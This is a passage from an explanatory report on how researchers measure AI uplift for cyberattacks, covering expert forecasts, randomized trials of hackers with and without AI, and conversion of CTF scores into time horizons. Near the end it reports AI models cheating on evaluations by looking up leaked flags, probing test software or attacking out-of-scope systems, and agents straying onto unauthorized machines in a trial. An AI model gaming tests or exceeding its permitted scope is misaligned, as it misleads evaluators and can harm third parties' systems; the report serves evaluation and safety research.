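The study's results on confidence are clearer. Participants with AI who said they were 100% confident scored about 45% on average, while equally confident participants without AI scored about 35%. Access to AI improved participants' answers and brought their confidence closer to their results, but they were still far too confident. They also seem to have misjudged how AI helped. Only 12% said its most useful contribution was detecting errors, but the study's analysis of their notes suggests that correcting major errors may explain more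 of the improvement than providing explanations or finding information.

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to classify those notes, so the last finding is tentative. But if people misjudge which part of the work AI improved, their estimates for individual phases of an attack may be less reliable than their estimate for the whole attack.

### Forecasts with a known outcome

METR also asked outside experts to predict the trial's results. Economists predicted that AI would cut the programmers' time by 39%, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. Both predictions were less accurate than the programmers' own. Someone without the measurements would probably have taken the close agreement between the two groups as a sign of accuracy.

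Experts can also underestimate how quickly AI will improve. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The typical expert did not expect this before 2030, but tests showed that a model released in April 2025 had already done it.

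The experts overestimated how much AI would help programmers and expected its progress in virology to come later than it did, so no single correction would fix both errors. The programming error was about uplift, meaning how much difference a model's abilities make to a person's work, while the virology error was about the abilities themselves. SaferAI's questions tell experts what the AI can do, so they don't have to forecast its abilities. The experts still have to estimate uplift, which METR's forecasters got wrong.

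Neither of these tests asked about the cost of cyberattacks, and no published estimate on that subject from DeepMind's or SaferAI's experts has yet been compared with a measured saving. Weather forecasters can adjust because they find out the next day whether it rained, but a security expert who estimates that a criminal group spent 40 days on reconnaissance will probably never learn the true figure. Experience with attacks therefore does not guarantee skill at estimating their cost.

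### Agreement and independence

Averaging several estimates helps because individual errors partly cancel out. It helps less if the experts make the same errors, for instance because they have read the same reports. If nine experts have all read that VoidLink would normally take three teams 30 weeks, they may give similar answers about the labour AI saves. Their agreement would add almost no evidence beyond the original figure, which came from an AI-written plan.

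A standard formula shows how much independence matters. If every pair of experts' errors has a correlation of r, then n experts are worth only

**effective number of experts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

Nine experts provide the equivalent of nine independent estimates if their errors are uncorrelated, but only 1.8 if the correlation is 0.5. Nobody has measured the correlation for these panels, but there are reasons to think it is well above zero. DeepMind's ten experts all worked for one company. SaferAI's nine received the same background material, and the project took its initial list of attack types from DeepMind's study, so even the two projects are not fully independent.

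How researchers combine answers also matters in a small panel. Suppose eight experts say that AI cuts the cost of a task by a factor of 2 and the ninth says 30. The mean is 5.1 and the median is 2. The ninth expert may have misunderstood the question or may be the only one who has used the latest model. Researchers can't tell which from nine numbers alone, so the experts' written reasons are as useful as their estimates.

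### Remedies with evidence behind them

Tests in other fields support some parts of SaferAI's procedure. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, found that asking separately for the lowest value, highest value, best guess and confidence made experts less overconfident. Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the same kind of two-round process with questions about the Great Barrier Reef, and found that judgements improved after discussion. Those judgements could be checked against answers that later became known, but the cyber estimates have no known answers to check against.

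Another remedy is to give more weight to experts who have shown they estimate well. Researchers include questions whose answers they know but the experts do not, score the replies, and weight the experts accordingly. Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 expert panels and found that this weighting usually predicted held-out answers better than equal weighting. SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises but weighted their estimates equally in the results.

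Good test questions about AI-assisted attacks used to be hard to find, but trials now provide some. For example, researchers could ask experts who haven't seen the RAND trial how much AI raised novices' completion rate on the easiest attack chain, then compare their answers with the measured increase of 18 percentage points. Because that figure is uncertain, researchers would need many such questions to separate skill from luck. Murray and colleagues propose a similar test for whole risk models, publishing a model's predictions before an uplift study begins and then comparing them with the results.

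To reduce anchoring, researchers should collect estimates before experts see a suggested number. SaferAI did this in part, since its experts answered the first round alone, but they could already see the baseline values. Researchers could give half the panel the baseline and ask the other half to estimate it, though this would make the group answering each question even smaller. When people can do the work being estimated, timing them is usually better than asking them how long it takes, as METR's study of programmers showed.

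## What happens when people with and without AI are timed on the same attack tasks?

Someone who has carried out an unfamiliar attack with AI can't then show how long it would have taken without it, because they now know how to do it. That is why the VoidLink case has no reliable baseline, and why the experts on DeepMind's and SaferAI's panels had to imagine one.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly decide which participants may use AI and give everyone the same tasks. This spreads skill, patience and motivation more or less evenly between the two groups, so the results of the group without AI show roughly how the other group would have done without it. If participants chose for themselves, the most motivated might pick AI, and they might have done better anyway. Random assignment can still put more of the best hackers in one group, but researchers can use statistics to estimate how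 much difference that is likely to make.

### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND's trial to learn how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 and let half of the 157 participants use AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots and had to carry out the advice themselves.

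The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Most of the gains among AI users were not statistically significant.

A rough calculation for novices' 18-point gain on the easiest attack chain shows how little that settles. Suppose 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, which is about what an even split would give, and that the completion rate rose from 30% to 48%. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is:

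**difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The interval runs from −3 to +39 percentage points, so the results are consistent both with an AI that slightly hindered novices and with one that more than doubled their completion rate. The trial is therefore poor evidence that 2025 chatbots made no difference.

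Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. The researchers think AI gave them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If much of the gain came from motivation, the result may overstate how much AI helps a criminal who is already motivated by money.

Refusals, by contrast, slowed some AI users down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those, or about one in five AI users, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial tested models with their safeguards on, so an attacker who finds a model that refuses less could gain more.

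### Timing only the people who finish

RAND's speed figures (2.2 times as fast with AI for novices, 1.4 times for technical participants) leave out everyone who failed. This can badly distort a comparison, because AI may change who finishes as well as how fast they finish.

Comparing average times only among people who finish can make AI appear to slow people down even when it helps them. Suppose two groups of ten similar people attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Without AI, two people finish, in three hours each. With AI, their two counterparts finish in one hour each, and four others who would have failed without it finish in five hours each. Six people do better with AI and nobody does worse, but the average time among finishers rises from 3 hours to 3.7.

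The same invented results give very different factors depending on the measure:

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time of those who finished | 3 hours | 3.7 hours | 0.8 |
| Average time worked by everyone | 7 hours | 5.4 hours | 1.3 |
| Total hours worked per success | 35 hours | 9 hours | 3.9 |
| Time of the two who finish either way | 3 hours | 1 hour | 3 |

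Hours per success is the most useful of these for estimating an attacker's costs because it includes failed attempts. But it depends on when people give up. If everyone stopped after four hours, the four slower AI users would fail too, and the factor would drop from 3.9 to 1.1.

The error can also make AI look faster than it is, if misleading answers from AI cause slower participants to give up and only the quick ones remain. In the RAND trial, though, more novices finished the easiest chain with AI, and the extra finishers may have been slower. If so, 2.2 would understate the saving for novices who could have finished without AI.

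Time-to-event analysis, which medical researchers use to study survival, makes better use of such data. It treats a person who hasn't finished after eight hours as someone whose time is longer than eight hours, and keeps them in the calculation. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, works out the share of people who have not yet finished by multiplying a fraction for each moment at which someone finishes:

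**share unfinished = product of (1 − number finishing ÷ number still working just before)**

In the example with AI, two of ten people finish after one hour, which leaves 80% still working. Four of the remaining eight finish after five hours, which leaves 80% × 50% = 40%. Without AI, 80% still haven't finished at the eight-hour limit. Plotting the two curves shows how AI changes the chance of finishing by any given hour, without making up a time for people who didn't finish.

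The method can also handle people who leave early, but only if they were as likely to finish as those who stayed. Suppose one of the AI users who never finished had gone home after two hours. Four of the remaining seven would then finish at five hours, and the estimated share of finishers would rise from 60% to 66%. That estimate is reasonable if the person left to catch a train, but too high if they left because they were stuck, which is probably more common in a hacking trial.

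### Twenty pairs of penetration testers

A later trial, reported in *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found a much clearer effect among people with experience. It studied penetration testing, in which specialists attack a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers matched 40 people in pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing, and randomly chose one member of each pair to have AI. In a trial this small, pairing prevents chance from putting most of the strongest testers in one group.

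Each participant had eight hours and a separate copy of the same network. They knew only its entry address and which parts they were allowed to attack. Only an outer zone was reachable from outside, so they had to break into it before they could reach the internal networks. The AI users had the agent Claude Code, connected to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers chose this combination partly because safety refusals rarely interrupted authorised work.

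Two security experts scored the severity of each proven weakness from 1 to 8 points. The researchers also ran the agent once without a tester. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends reporting results for people alone, AI alone, and people with AI.

| | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | |
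| Highest score | 158 | 135 | |
| Mean number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 (15%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | No |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI scored higher. If AI made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would happen about four times in 10,000. However, the best individual score came from a tester without AI.

The agent on its own scored higher than the average AI user but never reached the internal network. It kept working on one application in the outer zone, finding one weakness after another. One participant's agent started on the same application, but when progress stalled the participant moved it to a different one, and the agent then reached the internal network. Another participant accepted the model's conclusion that no openings were left and stopped. In these cases the person's main contribution was deciding where to spend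 the time. The agent ran alone only once, however, so the result doesn't show how often it would fail without a person.

### Why a higher score is not a lower cost

A cost-reduction factor compares what it costs to get the same result with and without AI. Yu and colleagues fixed the time and let the results vary, so the ratio of the scores, 65.95 to 26.75 or about 2.5, doesn't show that AI made the work 2.5 times cheaper. To calculate the reduction, we would also need to know how long people without AI would take to score 66.

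If they earned points at a steady rate, they would need about 20 hours, and the factor for labour would be 2.5. But testers usually find the easy weaknesses first. If the score grew with the square root of time, they would need about 49 hours, and the factor would be 6. Someone who had run out of ideas by the eighth hour might never earn enough points.

Points are also a poor measure of success because an attacker wants one route to the target, not a long list of weaknesses. Reaching the internal network is a better measure. The 20 people without AI had 160 hours in total and three got in, which is 53 hours per success. With AI, the same number of hours produced 13 successes, or about 12 hours each, so labour per success was lower by a factor of 4.3. The researchers estimated that using the model cost about 5% of what they paid participants. Including that cost lowers the factor to 4.1 if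 participants' pay is taken as the wage.

This estimate is more relevant to attackers than the ratio of scores, but it is very uncertain because it depends on only three successes without AI. A rough 95% interval, ignoring the pairing, runs from about 1.5 to 13. The estimate also assumes that everyone works the full eight hours, whereas a real attacker would move on once inside. The researchers recorded every participant's screen, so they could instead use the actual time each person took to get in.

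Using AI has some drawbacks that the eight hours don't measure. Reviewers had to check 411 claimed findings from the AI users and 139 from the others, and rejected about a quarter of the AI users' claims. An attacker would have to discard false leads too. Fifteen of the 20 AI users also strayed onto machines they had no permission to test, compared with two of the others. Criminals work without permission anyway, but an agent that strays onto other machines may give defenders more chances to notice it.

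### Teams that chose AI for themselves

Much larger numbers come from a three-day online competition in November 2025. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges. Hack The Box ran the contest and sells security training, which the report recommends.

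| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI ÷ rate without | Speed with AI ÷ speed without |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

Teams chose whether to enter with an agent, so these figures don't isolate the effect of AI as a randomised trial would. A team that set up an agent was probably more committed than one that tried a single challenge and left. Only 46% of the human teams solved anything, compared with 73% of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7.

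The headline ratio also depends on Hack The Box's method, which divides the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate for each challenge and then averages the results. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 50% of the time and human teams solve it 40% of the time, while on a second challenge the rates are 4% and 1%. The two ratios are 1.25 and 4, which average to 2.6. Dividing the average AI solve rate by the average human rate gives only 1.3. The company's method stops popular challenges from dominating the result, but it lets a few extra successes on a very hard challenge have a large effect.

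The top 5% of 120 AI teams is only six teams. Hack The Box selected them by their contest results, after AI had helped them, so some may have been ordinary teams with an excellent agent. Comparing them with the best human teams doesn't show how much faster an elite team becomes when it starts using AI.

The speeds are also limited to teams that solved each challenge. Published accounts disagree on which group was faster overall. In the company's report, AI teams were 43% faster, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams.

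At the other extreme, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one beginner, who was also one of the researchers. She had about six years' experience in systems work but had never attempted a hacking challenge. Using an open-source agent, she solved four of five challenges from an Austrian competition. For comparison, the researchers asked 29 people who had tried the competition's challenges how long each challenge had taken them.

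| Challenge | Beginner with AI | Average reported by others |
|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed | 7 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Cyber-Gateway | 1 hour | 0.8 hours |
| Nokia | 1 hour | 2.3 hours |
| KDF_Dream | Unsolved after 10 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 60-seconds-to-flag | 4 hours | 7.7 hours |

The result shows that a technically experienced newcomer could solve such challenges with the tools of the time. It doesn't show how much time AI saved her, because nobody knows how she would have done without it. The comparison group is a weak substitute because as few as four people answered for some challenges, respondents were recalling past work, and about half of those surveyed used AI for some of their own security tasks.

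### Do novices or experts gain more?

The RAND trial suggests that novices benefit from AI, and so does a study of reverse engineering, the work of figuring out what a program does without its original code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs each, with AI for one of the two, chosen at random. They scored each person's written explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the minutes spent. With AI, novices' score per minute rose by about 98%, to a level similar to the experts', while the experts' score per minute hardly changed.

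That measure rewards quick partial answers. Someone who scores 3 points in 30 minutes has a higher rate than someone who scores all 8 in 100 minutes, but only the second person has fully understood how to get the flag.

In Hack The Box's data, the gain in solve rate was largest across all teams, while the gain in speed was largest among the best teams. The best teams already solve most challenges, so they can improve mainly by working faster, while weaker teams have more room to solve extra ones. Likewise, AI can't raise novices' completion rate on tasks they fail even with its help, as happened on RAND's harder chains, or experts' completion rate on tasks they always complete. Researchers could therefore make either group appear to benefit more by choosing different tasks.

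Whether novices or experts appear to benefit more from AI can also depend on whether gains are measured in ratios or percentage points. If AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 15% and experts' from 60% to 80%, experts gain twice as many percentage points. But if each attempt costs the same as before, novices' cost per success falls by a factor of 3, and experts' by a factor of only 1.33.

Skill with AI is also different from skill at hacking. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 people at a 24-hour university contest. All of them had an AI assistant, so the study can't measure uplift. Some participants who knew little about hacking but had used AI a lot scored competitively, while people with moderate hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. Less expert users often wrote poor prompts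 or repeated a request in the hope of a better answer.

Even studies that assigned AI at random provide only weak evidence that it helps novices more than experts. RAND's novices gained 18 percentage points and its technical participants gained 5, a gap of 13 points. With 40 people in each of the four groups and completion rates like those assumed above, the 95% interval for that gap would run from about −17 to +43 points. Basque and colleagues found a significant gain for novices but not for experts, which does not show that the two gains differ significantly.

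The evidence so far suggests that AI improves novices' chances of success mostly on easier tasks, and that experts gain mainly speed, if anything. This may not hold for newer tools. RAND's participants had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves. Sperisen and colleagues later found that agents could complete the same challenges for users with no security expertise. Yu and colleagues gave participants an agent, but all of them had experience.

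### How many people does a trial need?

The chance that a trial detects a real effect is its statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If AI raised the true completion rate from 30% to 48%, a trial with 40 people in each group would have only about 40% power. The observed gain would be statistically significant only if it were about 21 percentage points or more. Significant gains in small trials therefore tend to be overestimates.

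| True completion rates | People per group, 5% significance level | People per group, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 30% without AI, 48% with | about 110 | about 190 |
| 30% without AI, 35% with | about 1,370 | about 2,330 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the stricter level for new claims about AI's effects. Few trials are large enough for either level. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants, or about 55 per group if split in two. Cyber trials are unlikely to reach thousands of participants because skilled hackers are hard to recruit and expensive to hire for a day.

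Researchers can learn more from a small sample by pairing people, as Yu and colleagues did, or by comparing each person's own work with and without AI, as Basque and colleagues did. The second design requires two different tasks of equal difficulty, because people who repeat a task already know it from their first attempt.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that such studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's work, and that seeking statistical power in them makes no sense. Detailed observation is useful, and Yu and colleagues relied on it to learn why the agent got stuck. But to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold such as a tenfold fall in cost, evaluators need a numerical estimate with a reasonably narrow interval. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks researchers with small samples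 to state what their trial could and could not have detected.

### Training, pay and hidden AI use

Tang and colleagues gave participants a two-minute video on the AI assistant before the contest began, but a determined attacker might practise for weeks. Trials with little training measure how much AI helps people who are new to it, which is useful for judging casual misuse but probably understates how much it could help a persistent criminal. Both groups should get the same security lessons, and only the lessons on using AI should differ. If only the AI group were trained in hacking, it would be unclear whether the AI or the training had improved its results.

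Pay affects effort. Tang and colleagues paid $10, Basque and colleagues gave a $50 gift card to those who finished both tasks, and Yu and colleagues paid about $150 for completing the study. None of these payments depended on solving anything, whereas a thief earns nothing from a failed break-in. STREAM warns that incentives may change performance dramatically. A large prize could reduce measured uplift by making people without AI persist until they succeed, or increase it by making people with AI check its answers more carefully. Researchers could test this by offering some participants in both groups a bonus for success.

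People assigned to work without AI may also use it secretly or come across it by accident, for example in the AI summaries that search engines now show. If one in five people in the comparison group got the full benefit of AI, a true gain of 22.5 percentage points would be measured as 18. Yu and colleagues recorded everyone's attack machine, which makes cheating easier to detect, but those recordings wouldn't show someone using AI on a phone.

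## How are capture-the-flag scores converted into hours of human work?

Researchers can run an AI agent on a hundred CTF challenges without recruiting anyone, so they can test each new model this way. The resulting scores aren't measured in time or money. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) expert-level challenges. AISI reported that a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. This large increase doesn't show whether the model can do an hour of a hacker's work or a week of it. To work that out, researchers need to know how long each challenge takes a person.

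### Three sources of human times

The most direct method is to pay specialists to do the tasks and time them. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR did this for programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The specialists averaged about five years' experience and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. For the main set of tasks, about 460 attempts produced 286 usable successes. The researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a few very slow attempts than an ordinary average does.

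People who fail a task leave no completion time, which is also a problem for the speed figures in the RAND trial. On METR's longer tasks, often fewer than half the attempts succeeded, so the recorded times come from the people who did best. Kwa and colleagues expect these tasks to be harder than their times suggest, which would make the AI models that solve them look less capable than they are. They still left failures out because some people seem to have given up out of boredom, or to move on to an easier task, which the pay scheme rewarded.

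Competitions provide human solve times at no extra cost. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024), a widely used benchmark of 40 professional-level CTF challenges, rates each one by its first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it in a contest. The hardest took 24 hours and 54 minutes. A typical team would take longer than these times suggest.

An invented example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose a typical team needs three hours for a challenge, and about two-thirds of teams take between 1.3 and 6.7 hours. If the logarithms of these times follow a bell curve, as is common for such data, the fastest of 100 teams will typically finish in about 25 minutes, and the fastest of 1,000 in about 14. The challenge gets a shorter rating only because more teams entered. These figures also measure how long a team took, not the total hours its members worked.

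*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) avoids the problem of exceptional teams by using the median participant's time from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag. However, this time includes any sleep or work on other challenges in between, and the median still excludes participants who never find the flag. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes AI agents reliably solving many types of challenge in live events, so a fast time in a recent contest may not be a human's.

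The third source is expert judgement, which is cheap and works for tasks nobody has time to attempt. However, estimates for the same task can vary. In one paper, AISI estimated that a simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert 14 hours, but a later post gave an estimate of roughly 20 hours for the same attack.

With any of these methods, the result also depends on which people the researchers choose. In the survey by Schachner and Wachter, beginners reported an average of 3 hours for the challenge CorpoFeed and experts about 37 minutes, although each group was small. Familiarity can matter more than skill. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make some routine repairs to METR's software as the staff who maintained it. AI models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. A human time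 therefore usually reflects how long a capable newcomer would take, and an attacker who already knows the target may need far less time.

### From human times to a time horizon

Once every task has a human time, researchers can estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task and recorded every run as a success or a failure. They then fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

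**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))**

Here t is the human time for the task and h is the 50% horizon. The expression b × (log₂ h − log₂ t) is the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Each time the task doubles in length, the log-odds fall by b. The curve uses the logarithm of time because going from 10 minutes to 20 is more like going from 4 hours to 8 than like adding 10 minutes to a 4-hour task.

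Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and b is 1:

| Human time for the task | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 88% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 73% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −1 | 27% |
| 16 hours | −2 | 12% |

The 80% horizon lies between the first two rows. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the task must be 1.39 doublings shorter than 4 hours. That gives 4 ÷ 2^1.39, or about 1.5 hours.

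Measured curves are often flatter than this, which puts the two horizons further apart. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *BRIDGE* (2026), which infers human times from models' successes and failures, estimates horizons for the best models of about 2 hours at 50% success and 40 minutes at 80%, a ratio of three. A horizon quoted without its success rate could therefore be off by a factor of three to six.

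A 50% horizon of 4 hours can describe a model that succeeds on half its attempts at every 4-hour task, or one that always solves half of the 4-hour tasks and never solves the rest. An attacker who can try a 4-hour task five times would succeed about 97% of the time with the first model, if the attempts are independent, but only 50% of the time with the second. Researchers therefore need to publish results for each task as well as the horizon, so that readers can distinguish between the two.

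A 4-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model works for 4 hours, or that it matches a person given 4 hours. When Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to their human specialists, who could spend up to 8 hours on a task, the specialists' horizon was only about 1.5 hours. The researchers think the pay scheme made that figure artificially low. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of about 110 minutes, as better than the specialists.

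### AISI's cyber horizons

AISI has published the most detailed series of time horizons for cyberattack skills. The first version, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, estimated the length of tasks that models complete 50% of the time, based entirely on experts' estimates of how long the tasks take humans. This horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months.

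The second version, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), is stricter. It raises the required success rate to 80% and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering and breaking into web applications. AISI timed experts on over a third of them and used estimates for the rest. Under these conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

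In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 34-fold at the newer rate, compared with 8-fold at the older one.

Two models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then far exceeded even the faster trend. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and doubling every 4.7 months would have raised its 16 minutes to about 45 minutes by April. Slightly better models existed at the time, but a starting point twice as high would still give only an hour and a half. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

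AISI cautions that it has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human timings for them, so a different six might have given a noticeably longer or shorter horizon. The trend is also based on a small number of models, but leaving out any one of them keeps the doubling time before Mythos Preview between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which suggests that no single model determines the trend. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate software tasks. It says the fitted curve is not a forecast, and that it can't tell whether the two newest models are an exception or the start of a faster trend.

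The growth rate of horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. If every human time were half its true value, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. This is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in their trend than in any one model's figure. The argument fails if the errors grow with task length, as they probably do when failed attempts go uncounted, and progress would then be faster than it looks.

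### Why published horizons differ

Other researchers have produced cyber horizons using different tasks and human times. Petrov and Volkov published theirs in May 2025. In July, Peters (2025) published *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, which he called a rough research note. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that a third study, by the AI safety organisation Lyptus Research, used 291 tasks with time estimates calibrated by ten security professionals.

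| Study | Human times | Success rate | Horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov, May 2025 | Median contest participant | 50% | About 1 hour | Not estimated |
| Peters, July 2025 | Largely estimates made with AI help | 50% | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, April 2026 | Estimates calibrated by professionals | 50% | 3.2 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |
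| AISI, May 2026 | Over a third timed, the rest estimated | 80% | Too long to measure | 4.7 months before the latest models |

The first two studies appeared within weeks of each other, yet the horizon in one is ten times that in the other. Differences in the human times probably explain part of the gap. Peters (2025) used first-solve times as the main guide for his other CTF estimates, and later agreed with a reader that this could be a significant reason his horizons were so short. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, he lists other weaknesses: he gave each model only one attempt per task, and all the longer tasks came from CTF contests.

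The rest of the gap may come from how well each team set up its agents. Petrov and Volkov drew on a contest in which outside teams entered their own agents. One of Petrov and Volkov's agents solved only 5 of the 62 challenges because they had not designed it to connect to other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. The best agent in the contest solved 20. Petrov and Volkov also describe an older benchmark on which GPT-4o originally solved up to 40% of the challenges, and 92% after five weeks of work on the software around it.

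Token limits have a similar effect. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that in the Lyptus study, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the limit went from 2 million to 10 million tokens. In a separate experiment, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token limit for the horizon series so that it can compare old and new models, but acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. An attacker can keep buying tokens as long as a success is worth the money.

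### Why a horizon is not a saving

A time horizon helps an attacker decide which tasks to give to AI. The saving also depends on what the attempts cost, how often they fail and how long someone spends checking them.

A task that takes a professional 1.5 hours costs $150 without AI, at $100 an hour. Suppose the model with the 4-hour horizon attempts it for $5 and succeeds 80% of the time, and the professional does the task by hand when the model fails, which adds $30 on average. If the professional can tell at once whether the attempt succeeded, the average cost is $35, a cost-reduction factor of 4.3. If checking each attempt takes ten minutes, the average cost rises to about $52 and the factor falls to 2.9. If checking takes an hour, the average cost is $135 and the factor is only 1.1, even though the model's horizon is still 4 hours.

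CTF challenges are close to the first case because the flag proves success, but other work needs review. When METR tested models on repairs to its own software, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to assess each attempt and contractors took 8. Some of the repairs took a maintainer only five minutes to do, so for those repairs, checking took up most of the time a model could have saved.

Models with similar abilities can also cost very different amounts to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed about equally well on the paper's CTF-style tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

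The cost of the labour a model replaces depends on the experience required as well as the number of hours. In the same comparison, AISI grouped its tasks by the experience they typically require, from a technical background with little security knowledge to more than ten years in the field.

### When the tasks run out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything in it. Petrov and Volkov used their own agent to choose 20 challenges for a March 2025 contest, aiming for AI to solve about half, but four of the seven agents that entered solved 19. In 2024, the best models could solve Cybench challenges that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes. Peters notes that by November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was solving about 82% of the challenges in Anthropic's version of Cybench on the first attempt.

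A benchmark can saturate sooner if its scoring rule allows several attempts. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), which also reports signs of saturation on Cybench, counts a challenge as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. Under that rule, a model with an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt would score about 88%.

If a model solves every task, its success rate never falls as tasks get longer, so its horizon can't be read off the curve. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so its tests can't distinguish a model with a horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 20 days. Longer tasks would fix this, but measuring how long they take people is expensive. Ten specialists who each spend 40 hours on one task at $100 an hour cost $40,000, and some of them will fail and provide no completion time.

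### Leaked solutions and shortcuts

Many contest challenges have published solutions, and an agent with internet access can look them up. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its test records for such cases and found that at least 0.3% of Cybench runs succeeded because the model had found the flag or a walkthrough online. It identified three cases from OpenAI's GPT-5, one from o3 and none from the other models. These are too few to change the overall result much, but the count can't include solutions a model memorised during training, since recalling one leaves no search in the record. A single leaked answer can also affect a time horizon more than a score if it belongs to one of the few long tasks.

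Models also try to bypass the task. In CTF tests covered by CyberScoop, AISI defined cheating as reaching the goal through a forbidden or out-of-scope action, such as attacking unrelated systems or probing the test software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI considers its counts of cheating lower bounds, because the automated monitor may have missed some cases.

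Some of these shortcuts, such as breaking into a machine in a way the test designer did not plan, would also help a real attacker. But a model that reads the flag from the scoring system has skipped the work that the human time measures, so its success should not count towards the horizon. Evaluators therefore have to read the records of successful runs, especially on long tasks, and decide which kind of shortcut the model took.

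### Tasks with one known answer

A CTF player knows that a solution exists, because someone built the challenge around it. A person studying a real system doesn't know whether it has a usable weakness, and may spend days finding out that it has none. The player also knows when the challenge is solved, because software can confirm the flag immediately.

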